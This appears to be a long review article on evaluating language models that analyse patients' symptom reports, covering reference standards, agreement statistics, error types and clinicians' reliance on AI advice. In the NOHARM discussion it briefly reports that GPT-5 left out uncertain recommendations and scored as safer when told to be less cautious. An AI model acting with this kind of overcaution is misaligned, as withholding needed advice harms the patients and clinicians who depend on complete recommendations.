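Experts can weigh a whole case, but they often disagree. The three clinicians in the Sentinel study were unanimous on only 214 of the 500 readings (42.8%). One rated 0.8% of readings as emergencies, and another rated 16% as emergencies. When Kim and colleagues replaced the majority vote with the highest urgency any clinician had chosen, Sentinel's sensitivity for actionable cases fell from 88.5% to 80.0%. Leaving out the 33 readings without a majority probably also raised Sentinel's scores, since these were presumably among the hardest.

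Experts agree more when the question is narrow. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, two doctors reviewed 300 ambulance charts for errors in giving epinephrine and agreed 96% of the time. Some of the disagreements between the doctors and the model were reasonable differences of judgement.

One remedy is to ask more experts to review the cases where the model and the majority differ, but the choice of cases matters. According to the abstract of the Sentinel paper, "all agent overtriage cases underwent independent clinical adjudication", but the two doctors re-graded only 17 of the 105, those where Sentinel's grade was at least two levels above the majority's. They could see Sentinel's reasoning and the earlier grades. After discussion, they fully supported Sentinel in 11 cases, chose a level between Sentinel's and the majority's in six, and found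 no true overtriage.

The experts re-graded none of the 38 undertriaged readings. The published totals imply that two of these were graded at least two levels too low, and a clinic would most want those two explained. Experts who review only the cases in which a model was more cautious than the majority may find that its caution was justified, but they can't find out what it missed. A fairer check would mix both kinds of disagreement with cases on which everyone agreed, and hide from the experts which grade came from the model.

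The medical record is cheaper to use because it already exists, but staff leave things out of it. *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text* (McMurry, Phelan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well GPT-4 and the diagnosis codes in patients' records matched experts' reading of emergency department notes for 11 symptoms of respiratory infection. It used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is high only when both are high. The codes scored 45.1% in Boston and 26.9% in Indiana, while GPT-4 scored 91.4% and 94.0%. A study that treated the codes as the right answers would have marked many of GPT-4's correct findings as fabrications. Even the full notes contain only what a patient mentioned and a clinician thought worth writing down.

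Later outcomes, such as a hospital admission within a week, don't depend on an assessor's opinion of the case, but they do depend on the care the patient receives. If a nurse responds to an alert, arranges fluids and keeps the woman with bowel cancer out of hospital, a correct alert will look like a false alarm. The alert could also look correct because she was admitted for something unrelated, such as a broken hip. Kim and colleagues decided that following up single readings wasn't feasible with old data.

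Even a small change in the reference standard can alter the result. *Development of a keyword library for capturing PRO-CTCAE-focused “symptom talk”* tested a list of 1,320 search terms on conversations between cancer patients and their doctors. The list scored an F1 of 0.82 when only the symptoms on a standard questionnaire counted, and 0.61 when the researchers used a broader definition of a symptom.

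### Agreement beyond chance

When two reviewers each label the same 100 analyses as safe or unsafe, they will agree on some of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

| | Reviewer B: safe | Reviewer B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, which looks excellent. But each of them calls 94% of the analyses safe, so even if they had handed out their labels at random they would both have said "safe" 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4% of the time and both "unsafe" 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.4% of the time. That makes 88.7% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

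κ = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.29 is low. It is low because the reviewers agreed on only two of the ten analyses in the table that at least one of them called unsafe. When one answer is very rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers agree on most cases, because chance agreement is then so high. Studies should therefore publish the whole table along with the kappa.

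Kim and colleagues used a version of kappa for more than two raters to measure Sentinel's consistency. They ran it five times on each of 100 readings and treated each run as a separate rater. Overall kappa was 0.85, and Sentinel gave the same rating all five times for 83 readings. However, more than half of its ratings were "not an issue", which rarely changed between runs. For "urgent", kappa was only 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.81. A clinic would run the model once per reading, and for some patients the result would determine whether someone called that day or up to two weeks later.

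### Reading symptoms from patients' words

Before a model can judge urgency from a patient's message, it has to recognise the symptoms in it. Two studies from 2026 tested this step.

St. Jude Children's Research Hospital's *Artificial intelligence learns to make sense of childhood cancer survivors’ health care* (2026) describes interviews with 30 survivors aged 8 to 17 and their caregivers. Two experts marked passages about pain and fatigue and classified how these affected the child's physical, social or cognitive life. The researchers then gave the same transcripts to ChatGPT-4o and Llama-3.1 and compared four styles of prompt on 819 passages. Prompts with few or no examples gave unstable and inaccurate results. Results were better with two longer styles, one that guided the model through the task step by step and one that had it write out relevant background knowledge first.

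With the better prompts, both models recognised physical and cognitive effects well and social effects moderately well. The ASCO Post's *Prompting Strategies May Improve Symptom Monitoring in Childhood Cancer Survivors* adds that Llama-3.1 was the more sensitive model but raised more false alarms, especially about physical and social effects. The 819 passages came from only 30 families, so they provide much less independent evidence than 819 unrelated passages would. An interviewer had also asked about pain and fatigue, whereas a patient typing into a free-text box may write only half a sentence about them. St. Jude states that clinical use will require much more testing.

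Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, built a test that anyone can reuse. They cut transcripts of 264 simulated medical interviews into 3,085 short excerpts. Two people annotated each excerpt for 16 symptoms, and a third settled disagreements. They then tested nine models on detecting whether an excerpt mentioned any symptom and, if so, which.

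GPT-4.1 did best on the first question, with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 0.90. The smallest Llama-3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, had a sensitivity of 1.00 but a positive predictive value of 0.69. Because 68% of the excerpts contained a symptom, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored almost the same. Its F1 would have been 0.81, close to the Llama model's 0.82 and above the 0.79 of GPT-4.1 Nano, which could tell some of the excerpts apart. A clinic that chose a model by sensitivity or F1 alone could end up with one that flags nearly everybody.

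When identifying specific symptoms, the models mostly erred by missing them. GPT-4.1 was right 90% of the time when it reported pain, but it found only 62% of the excerpts that mentioned pain. Across the nine models, sensitivity ranged from 53% to 69% for pain, from 61% to 68% for shortness of breath and from 78% to 86% for cough. A nurse who checked only the symptoms listed in the output would find few mistakes and could easily conclude that the model was reliable.

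These figures probably understate what current models can do. Davis and colleagues used older models and deliberately basic prompts, and cutting the transcripts into short pieces may have removed useful context. GPT-4, an even older model, came much closer to the experts in McMurry and colleagues' study. There, doctors had already put the patients' complaints into medical language, and the researchers had tuned the prompts. So the type of text and the prompt seem to matter at least as much as the age of the model.

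A model's score on a symptom isn't trustworthy if people can't label that symptom consistently. In the benchmark study, agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.99 for nausea but 0.68 for poor appetite and 0.55 for trouble drinking fluids, although the last appeared in only 27 excerpts. When a patient is vomiting at home, one of the first things a nurse needs to know is whether she can drink.

A prompt that works in one setting may not work in another. Step-by-step prompts helped with the survivors' interviews, but in *Extracting Quality-of-Life Information of Patients Diagnosed With Breast Cancer*, they made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B worse at finding quality-of-life problems in forum posts. The model started to speculate about indirect symptoms. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, a better prompt raised sensitivity on Dutch emergency reports from 0.81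 to 0.86 and slightly improved specificity. A published score applies only to the model, prompt and kind of text tested, so a clinic that changes any of these needs to test again.

Even a model that read every message perfectly would miss symptoms that patients don't write about. *Characterizing Cancer Symptom Experiences and Related Psychosocial Concerns Through Chinese Social Media* found that patients mentioned pain almost three times as often as fatigue. Yet in a programme that gave questionnaires to more than 50,000 cancer patients, fatigue had the worst average score of the six problems measured. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that people often don't mention fatigue unless someone asks. A clinic that replaced its questionnaire with free text and an LLM would risk missing it.

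## Kinds of error and the harm they can do

A model that identifies every symptom in a patient's report can still get the trend, cause or urgency wrong, or recommend something the patient can't do. Each error leads staff to make a different mistake, and some errors are much easier to spot than others.

### One patient over four weeks

An invented patient can illustrate the differences. He is 66, lives alone and is having radiotherapy for throat cancer. Every Monday he rates his pain and mood on a form where 10 means the worst possible pain but the best possible mood.

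| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain (10 = worst) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Mood (10 = best) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weight (kg) | 72.0 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| Free text | "Sore throat" | "Living on soup" | "Tablets stick, so I crush them" | "Cough every time I drink. Probably nothing" |

A sound analysis would report that his pain has doubled, his mood has dropped from 8 to 3 and he has lost 3.6 kg, or 5% of his weight, in three weeks. It would also mention the crushed tablets and the cough. The treatment has probably made his throat so sore that he can't swallow properly, and some of what he drinks may be going into his lungs. Someone should call him today, arrange a swallowing assessment, refer him to a dietitian and find him liquid painkillers.

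The next table follows the data from the numbers on the form to the advice, with one possible error at each point.

| Error | What the model writes | What staff would do wrongly | Does the text alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread value or scale | "Mood score improved from 8 to 3" | Not ask about low mood | No, the reader needs to know which end of the scale is good |
| Missed trend | "Weight 68.4 kg, little changed since last week" | Put off the dietitian | No, the reader needs all four weights |
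| Fabrication | "No fever" | Not ask for his temperature | No, but a search for the entry would |
| Omission | Nothing about the cough | Not arrange a swallowing assessment | No |
| Wrong cause | "Weight loss probably due to low mood" | Refer him to a counsellor and leave his swallowing untreated | Perhaps, if the summary mentions the soup and the tablets |
| Wrong urgency | "Discuss at next week's appointment" | Leave him for a week | Yes, if the summary mentions the cough |
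| Wrong action | "Advise him to drink more water" | Give advice that could send more fluid into his lungs | Yes, if the summary mentions the cough |
| Ignored circumstances | "Start slow-release morphine tablets" | Prescribe tablets that he will crush, which releases the whole dose at once | Only if the summary mentions the crushing |

A nurse who checks the numbers against the form will still pass the sentence about mood, because both numbers are correct. She could easily pass the one about weight too, because the patient loses 1.2 kg a week, less than 2% of his weight, and a thick jumper could account for that much on any one Monday.

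If the model's summary leaves out the patient's cough, advice to wait a week and drink more water looks reasonable. An assessor who scored the omission and each piece of advice separately would count three errors, although fixing the omission might have prevented the other two. It is more useful to record the earliest error in each analysis and then note what followed from it.

The patient's own words can mislead a model about urgency. Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies*, describes a test in which OpenAI's consumer health app was almost 12 times more likely to play down symptoms after a simulated patient or friend called them minor. A model used in a clinic might make the same error when a patient describes a symptom as "probably nothing".

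### How often and how badly

A rare error may do much more harm than a common one. Suppose that in 1,000 analyses a model gets the patient's weight slightly wrong in 100 and leaves out a dangerous symptom in five. A simple count would make the weight errors look like the bigger problem.

One remedy is to grade each error by the harm it could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) does this for the advice that LLMs give to doctors. In its main score, a moderate error counts eight times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much. On this scale, the five omissions, counted as severe, would total 120 points, and the 100 wrong weights, if all were mild, would total 100.

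The weights are a convention. Wu and colleagues chose them because small changes barely altered the ranking of the models, and nobody has measured whether a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. A clinic should therefore look at the number of errors at each grade as well as the total.

### Finding a problem and choosing the right action

Some of the best evidence on real patients comes from medication reviews, in which a clinician checks whether someone's medicines are still safe and suitable. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released that August, on the coded health records of adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The records contained diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but no free-text notes.

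The researchers selected 300 patients. One hundred matched a known prescribing hazard, such as taking methotrexate without folic acid, and another 100 were similar patients who matched none. The last 100 also matched none, and the model had flagged half of them as needing a change. An expert clinician judged the model's output for 277 patients, after the researchers excluded 23 because of poor data.

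The model did very well on the usual measures. It flagged all 206 patients who needed a change (100% sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 59 of the other 71 (83.1% specificity).

But a review must also identify a flagged patient's issues and propose the right action. Of the 206 patients who needed a change, the model identified every issue correctly in 121. It also proposed the right action in 71 of those, which is about one in three of all the patients who needed a change. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, its whole output was correct for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%).

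In 28 patients, every issue the model flagged was real, but it missed others. A doctor who confirmed each flagged issue might well not have looked for the ones it missed.

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures into five patterns:

- Overconfidence (51 failures). The model acted where it should first have found out more. For example, it recommended withholding methotrexate from a patient with a rheumatic disease without consulting the specialist, which could have caused a relapse.
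- Guidelines applied without regard to the patient (49). A frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure had come off four heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all of them.
- Misunderstanding how care works in practice (30). A woman took ramipril as one tablet of 2.5 mg and one of 1.25 mg, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model treated the smaller one as a duplicate and recommended stopping it.
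- Factual errors (25). The model was wrong in three different ways about Monomil XL, a heart medicine, and in one case took it for an opioid.
- An unsafe route to the right goal (23). For a 76-year-old woman on amitriptyline, the model recommended stopping at once, when she needed to reduce the dose gradually.

So only 14% of the failures came from wrong facts. Connecting the model to a drug database might have corrected the mistakes about Monomil XL, but it wouldn't have shown that the 80-year-old woman had other priorities.

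Better instructions may not be enough either. The prompt already explained that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, and instructed the model to consider whether the patient was near the end of life, but the model still made both kinds of mistake. The prompt also called for decisive advice, such as "Stop diltiazem" rather than "Review cardiac medications", and Normand and colleagues accept that this may have added to the overconfidence.

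A clinician graded the harm each failure would probably have caused if staff had followed the advice without checking it, and expected none from 48.3% of the failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. In the one potentially severe failure, the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately and did not account for the patient's need for it to control her heart rate. Normand and colleagues warn that reviews of long-term medicines may offer fewer chances to do serious harm than urgent decisions do. Like the risk scores in Taichung, this grading works better for bad advice than for problems the model never mentioned.

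The model did worse with sicker patients. Its average score was 0.83 out of 1 for people on up to four medicines and 0.65 for people on 15 or more, who probably have the most to gain from a review.

The sensitivity of 100% is probably too high, because the clinician could see the model's output while judging each patient. Normand and colleagues estimated the effect by running the model ten times on each patient. It usually flagged the same patients again, but when it had first found nothing wrong, it raised an issue in 37% of later runs. At these rates, a new run would agree with the clinician in 87.8% of cases about whether the patient needed a change. The run the clinician saw agreed in 95.7%. If the clinician had judged independently, the two rates should have been about the same.

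### Why the records could not supply the right answers

Normand and colleagues first looked into taking the right answers from the records, which would have let them test far more patients. After a structured medication review, NHS staff can enter a code such as "recommendation to stop drug treatment" or "recommendation to continue". If these codes reliably showed which patients had a problem, medicines should have changed much more often after a review coded "stop".

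Medication changed within three months in 30.8% of cases after reviews coded as finding an issue and in 30.2% after reviews coded as finding none. Using a period other than three months didn't separate the two groups any better. A researcher who used later medication changes as the reference standard would therefore have marked the model right or wrong almost regardless of what the reviewer had found.

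A code and a later change might not match for ordinary reasons that the codes don't record. A doctor may record a problem but leave the medicine alone because the patient wants to keep it, or change it a month later for an unrelated reason.

The prescribing rules the researchers used to find high-risk patients were more informative but still unreliable. The clinician disagreed with the rules for 22 of the 73 patients they flagged, although 20 of those 22 had some other problem.

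A clinic that wants to test a model on its own old symptom reports could first check whether patients whose reports staff coded as "worse" were more likely than the others to get a call or a new prescription. If they weren't, neither the codes nor the calls and prescriptions can serve as the right answers for judging the model.

### What a model leaves out

A nurse can catch a fabrication by looking for the form entry that supports the sentence, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. She must reread the whole form to find it, and if she does that for every patient, the model saves her no reading.

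Missing actions are even harder to notice. The invented patient wrote on his form that he coughs when he drinks, but not that he needs a swallowing assessment, so only someone who already knows he needs one will see that the advice is incomplete. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks exactly like a complete one, and that people trust it more if the model is usually right.

Their benchmark, NOHARM, measures these missing actions. Its 100 cases cover ten specialties and are based on real questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 across all cases, and three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that all three rated 9 counts as a severe error of omission, and recommending one that all three rated 1 counts as a severe error of commission.

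A doctor can at least read a dangerous recommendation and object to it. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted her next infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab despite a severe reaction to an earlier one. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The dangerous recommendation came from Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which advised going ahead cautiously, after giving her other medicines to dampen any reaction.

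A mid-2026 revision of the study has results for 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Following a system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports that omissions made up 50.2% of all errors but 76.6% of severe ones in the study's first edition, which covered 31 systems. Counting errors without grading their severity would therefore understate the harm from omissions. Caution could make a model less safe. GPT-5 tended to leave out uncertain recommendations, and its safety score rose when the researchers told it to be less cautious.

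Wu and colleagues say the NOHARM rates describe performance against a checklist, not how often patients would come to harm. An LLM did the scoring. It agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting. The cases were doctors' questions about puzzling outpatients, so the rates for weekly symptom forms could be quite different.

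Whether omissions or fabrications matter more also depends on the task. Normand and colleagues point out that in Asgari and colleagues' study of clinical notes, fabrications were far more likely than omissions to matter clinically. This needn't conflict with NOHARM, because a note can leave out much of a conversation without affecting the patient's care, whereas a treatment plan that leaves out the essential test has failed. An analysis of symptom data is part summary and part plan, so a clinic should count both kinds of error.

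A clinical team should also count omissions on the kind of case it handles. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on one question about harm reduction, where the other five models scored 1 or 2, but it scored 0 on several questions in another group. An average over all the questions would hide this variation.

For cancer clinics, the most relevant omissions may be rare or late side effects of treatment. Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, gave seven models the profiles of 21 invented patients treated with radiotherapy and asked for the likely side effects. They compared the answers with a list based on consent forms from two American hospitals, which a team including more than seven specialists had developed. The list marked each effect as common,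 uncommon, rare or extremely rare, and as short-term or long-term.

The models reliably named common short-term effects but tended to miss rare and long-term ones. Some gave broad lists with many wrong entries, while others gave mostly correct lists that left out a great deal. Small changes in the records also changed the lists substantially, as when the researchers added the part of the body to the word "radiation", for example "radiation (left breast, chest wall)".

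Seah and colleagues didn't test whether the models could explain a new symptom. But a model that leaves late effects of radiotherapy off a list may well also miss them when a patient reports a new problem years after treatment, and attribute the problem to a more common cause.

When the prompt required 20 to 30 side effects, about as many as the specialists' list contained for a typical patient, the models added more wrong entries and few extra correct ones. Giving them the specialists' full list to choose from worked much better, improving both accuracy and completeness for every model, partly because the task was easier when they no longer had to generate the entries themselves.

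A clinic can use the same approach by, for example, listing in its prompt the ten findings that matter most in patients having throat radiotherapy and requiring an answer for each. A missing answer about swallowing would then be easy to see. Yang and colleagues improved RECOVER's coverage in much the same way. However, a checklist covers only what its writers thought of, so someone still needs to read the free text.

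### The comparison with current care

Clinicians make mistakes too, so a model with a high error rate could still improve on current care. Basch and colleagues reported that care teams miss up to half of their patients' symptoms. Normand and colleagues cite estimates that medication errors cause between 1,700 and 22,000 deaths a year in the UK, and say that the NHS lacks the staff to carry out all the medication reviews it is supposed to. A flawed analysis on Monday might still help a patient whose form nobody would otherwise read until Thursday.

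Wu and colleagues make this argument with an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing. Recommending nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, more than the advice of any model they tested. But this is a weak comparison for a clinic where a nurse already reads the forms and calls patients. Such a clinic has to compare the model with the nurse.

A fairer comparison included 101 American doctors, who each wrote plans for six of the cases: two with ordinary reference sources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. The doctors' plans were better when they could use AI, but still scored below those of the leading models working alone, partly because the doctors left out some of GPT-5.4's good suggestions. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, those plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4's, so the doctors must have thought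 of things that the model missed.

This is fairly strong evidence that a model can reduce omissions in a written plan, but weaker evidence that doctors give worse care than a model, because the same strict scoring applied to both and a doctor typing a plan for an online study may leave out advice she would give any patient in person.

Evidence from working clinics supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Normand and colleagues describe a trial in Nairobi in which clinicians whose records system included a GPT-4o safety check made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Patients' reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly between the two groups.

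A model and a nurse with the same error rate wouldn't be equally risky. A nurse who misreads the mood scale affects the patients she sees that day, while a model may repeat the mistake in every clinic that uses the same prompt. Once someone notices, though, one correction can fix it everywhere.

In a fair test for symptom data, researchers would give the same forms to nurses with and without the model's analysis, and grade what each group missed by the harm it could do. Normand and colleagues did not compare the model with clinicians working without it, and the doctors in Wu and colleagues' study answered questions written by other doctors. Neither study shows how a model would compare with an experienced nurse who reads the forms herself.

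## Reviewing a recommendation before acting on it

The usual safeguard against these errors is for a clinician to review the model's output before anyone acts on it. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* quotes a researcher, Bitterman, who considers a human in the loop essential but says it "isn't a single solution". How well review protects patients depends on how many wrong recommendations the reviewer stops and how many good ones she rejects. Review also takes time. Researchers have studied all three effects, mostly with doctors and mostly in simulations.

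### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the model recommends telling the hypothetical man with throat cancer to drink more water, and a nurse must approve the message before he receives it. She needs five things to catch the mistake.

- Access to the source data: she can open his weekly forms, because he mentioned the cough in his free text and the model's summary may have left it out.
- Competence: she knows what a cough while drinking can mean during radiotherapy to the throat.
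- Time: she has the few minutes it takes to read four forms and think about them.
- An independent judgement: she has formed her own idea of what he needs, so she has something to compare the recommendation with.
- Power to refuse: she can reject or change the recommendation, and nobody penalizes her for holding up the queue.

A signature doesn't prove any of these. For example, a newly qualified nurse who normally works on a surgical ward might have half an hour to review sixty recommendations, or thirty seconds per patient. Her screen shows a summary, a recommendation and an "Approve" button for each patient, but she has no login for the system that holds the forms. She must justify any rejection in writing to the head of department. If she approves all sixty, the hospital's records will correctly state that a registered nurse approved every recommendation, even though she had almost no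 chance of catching the one about the water.

US medical device rules have their own test of whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, but a product could pass that test and still be used in a clinic like this one.

Using an AI tool every day may also make clinicians worse at the task they are supposed to check. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on how AI affects doctors' reasoning, including a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of cases before their centres introduced an AI detection tool and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop.

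### How many errors get through

Suppose a model makes N recommendations, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share d of the wrong ones. The number of wrong recommendations that staff act on is then

N × e × (1 − d)

If 5% of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, staff act on 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 20 wrong recommendations. Without review, they would act on 50.

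Reviewers also reject good advice. If they turn down 10% of the 950 right recommendations, 95 good ones are lost.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Recommendation wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Review cut the share of wrong recommendations among those staff acted on from 5% to 2.3%. But about three in four of the recommendations that reviewers rejected were correct.

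Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a rejection. The patient loses little if the nurse replaces the recommendation with an equally good plan of her own. If the patient gets nothing instead, the clinic has lost 95 good recommendations to stop 30 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if acting on a bad recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as losing a good one.

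This review is harder to justify when the model is more accurate. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the same reviewers would stop six bad ones and reject 99 good ones. Their review would then do more good than harm only if acting on a bad recommendation were more than 16 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. A clinic that upgrades its model should therefore reassess how its staff review the output.

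The formula uses one catch rate for all errors, but some are harder to catch than others. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations contain a visible mistake and the other 20 leave something out. Reviewers who catch 80% of the visible mistakes and 30% of the omissions still catch 60% overall, but 14 of the 20 errors they miss are omissions. In Wu and colleagues' study, omissions made up most of the severe errors, so a 60% catch rate could protect patients less than it seems to.

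### Appropriate reliance

Clinicians rely on advice appropriately when they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Appropriate | Under-reliance: good advice is lost |
| Advice wrong | Over-reliance: staff act on an error | Appropriate |

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, leads people to rely too much on a machine's advice. The opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine, leads them to rely on it too little.

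A clinician who accepts wrong advice may not be showing automation bias, because she might have made the same mistake on her own. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what clinicians decide when they can't see the advice.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by an LLM, all based on difficult cases. The doctor could see the assistant's suggestions in 140 of the 260 consultations. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctor anything. The doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses, and three other doctors judged these without knowing who had seen the suggestions.

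The next table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's leading suggestion.

| | Doctor saw the suggestion | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Assistant wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors who had not seen the assistant's recommendation made the same mistakes as the assistant 40% of the time, compared with 57% for doctors who had seen it. Only the difference, about 17 percentage points, could be due to automation bias, and with so few consultations it could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

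Seeing the assistant's suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it by about 18 points when it was right and about 16 when it was wrong, which suggests that they had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. They still gained overall because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's three in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones. It came first in 56% and 51%, a difference that could again be chance.

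Doctors also sometimes rejected a wrong suggestion without finding the right diagnosis. The assisted doctors put the right diagnosis first in 79 consultations. If these include all 73 in which they matched a right suggestion, the doctors put the right diagnosis first in only six of the 51 consultations in which the assistant was wrong. The same subtraction for the unassisted doctors gives 14 out of 47. Cusacovich and colleagues don't make this comparison and the numbers are small, but wrong suggestions may have distracted even the doctors who didn't adopt them.

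The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases (a gain of 44 points) and to do slight harm in the easiest quarter (a loss of 8). This pattern is less reliable than it looks because the researchers ranked difficulty by how the unassisted doctors had done in the same study. A case that those doctors got wrong through bad luck therefore counted as hard and made the assistant look useful. The unassisted doctors also couldn't look anything up, unlike doctors in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

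### Reviewers who miss planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had a written draft to approve, which is closer to how a clinic might handle messages about symptoms. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarizes the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained either a factual inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission.

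According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors didn't properly fix the errors, a catch rate of 25% to 35%. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, reviewers with that catch rate would miss 33 to 38 of the 50 wrong ones, compared with 20 at the assumed catch rate of 60%.

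These figures also imply that some doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted these drafts as carefully reviewed. Meanwhile, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload.

The study was small, no real patient was at risk, and its four errors can't represent every kind of mistake. Clinicians may treat drafts more sceptically in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The review doesn't establish whether those edits removed the mistakes.

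Training is an obvious way to help clinicians catch errors in a model's recommendations. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial among doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a 20-hour course on LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. The 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

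*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

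These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the doctors' scores on those must have been about 28 points lower. Bad advice can still mislead trained doctors. But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none.

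These trials follow a mammography experiment, described by Sánchez, in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI cut the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

An AI's omissions can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Similarly, a nurse may be more likely to overlook a patient's cough after reading a summary that leaves it out.

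### Whether an explanation helps

Developers often add an explanation so that the reviewer can check how the model reached its advice. Two experiments tested this practice, and neither provides strong evidence for it.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

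Radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher for those who saw a single diagnosis and 2.5 points higher for those who saw a ranked list, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when the model gave a ranked list of diagnoses. If the first diagnosis on the list was incorrect, they gave it as their own answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the reasons beside it were sound. They followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time when the model gave a single diagnosis, and 30% of the time when it gave step-by-step reasoning. Each format had only four to seven wrong cases, and the cases differed between formats, so some of the gap may reflect which cases the model got wrong.

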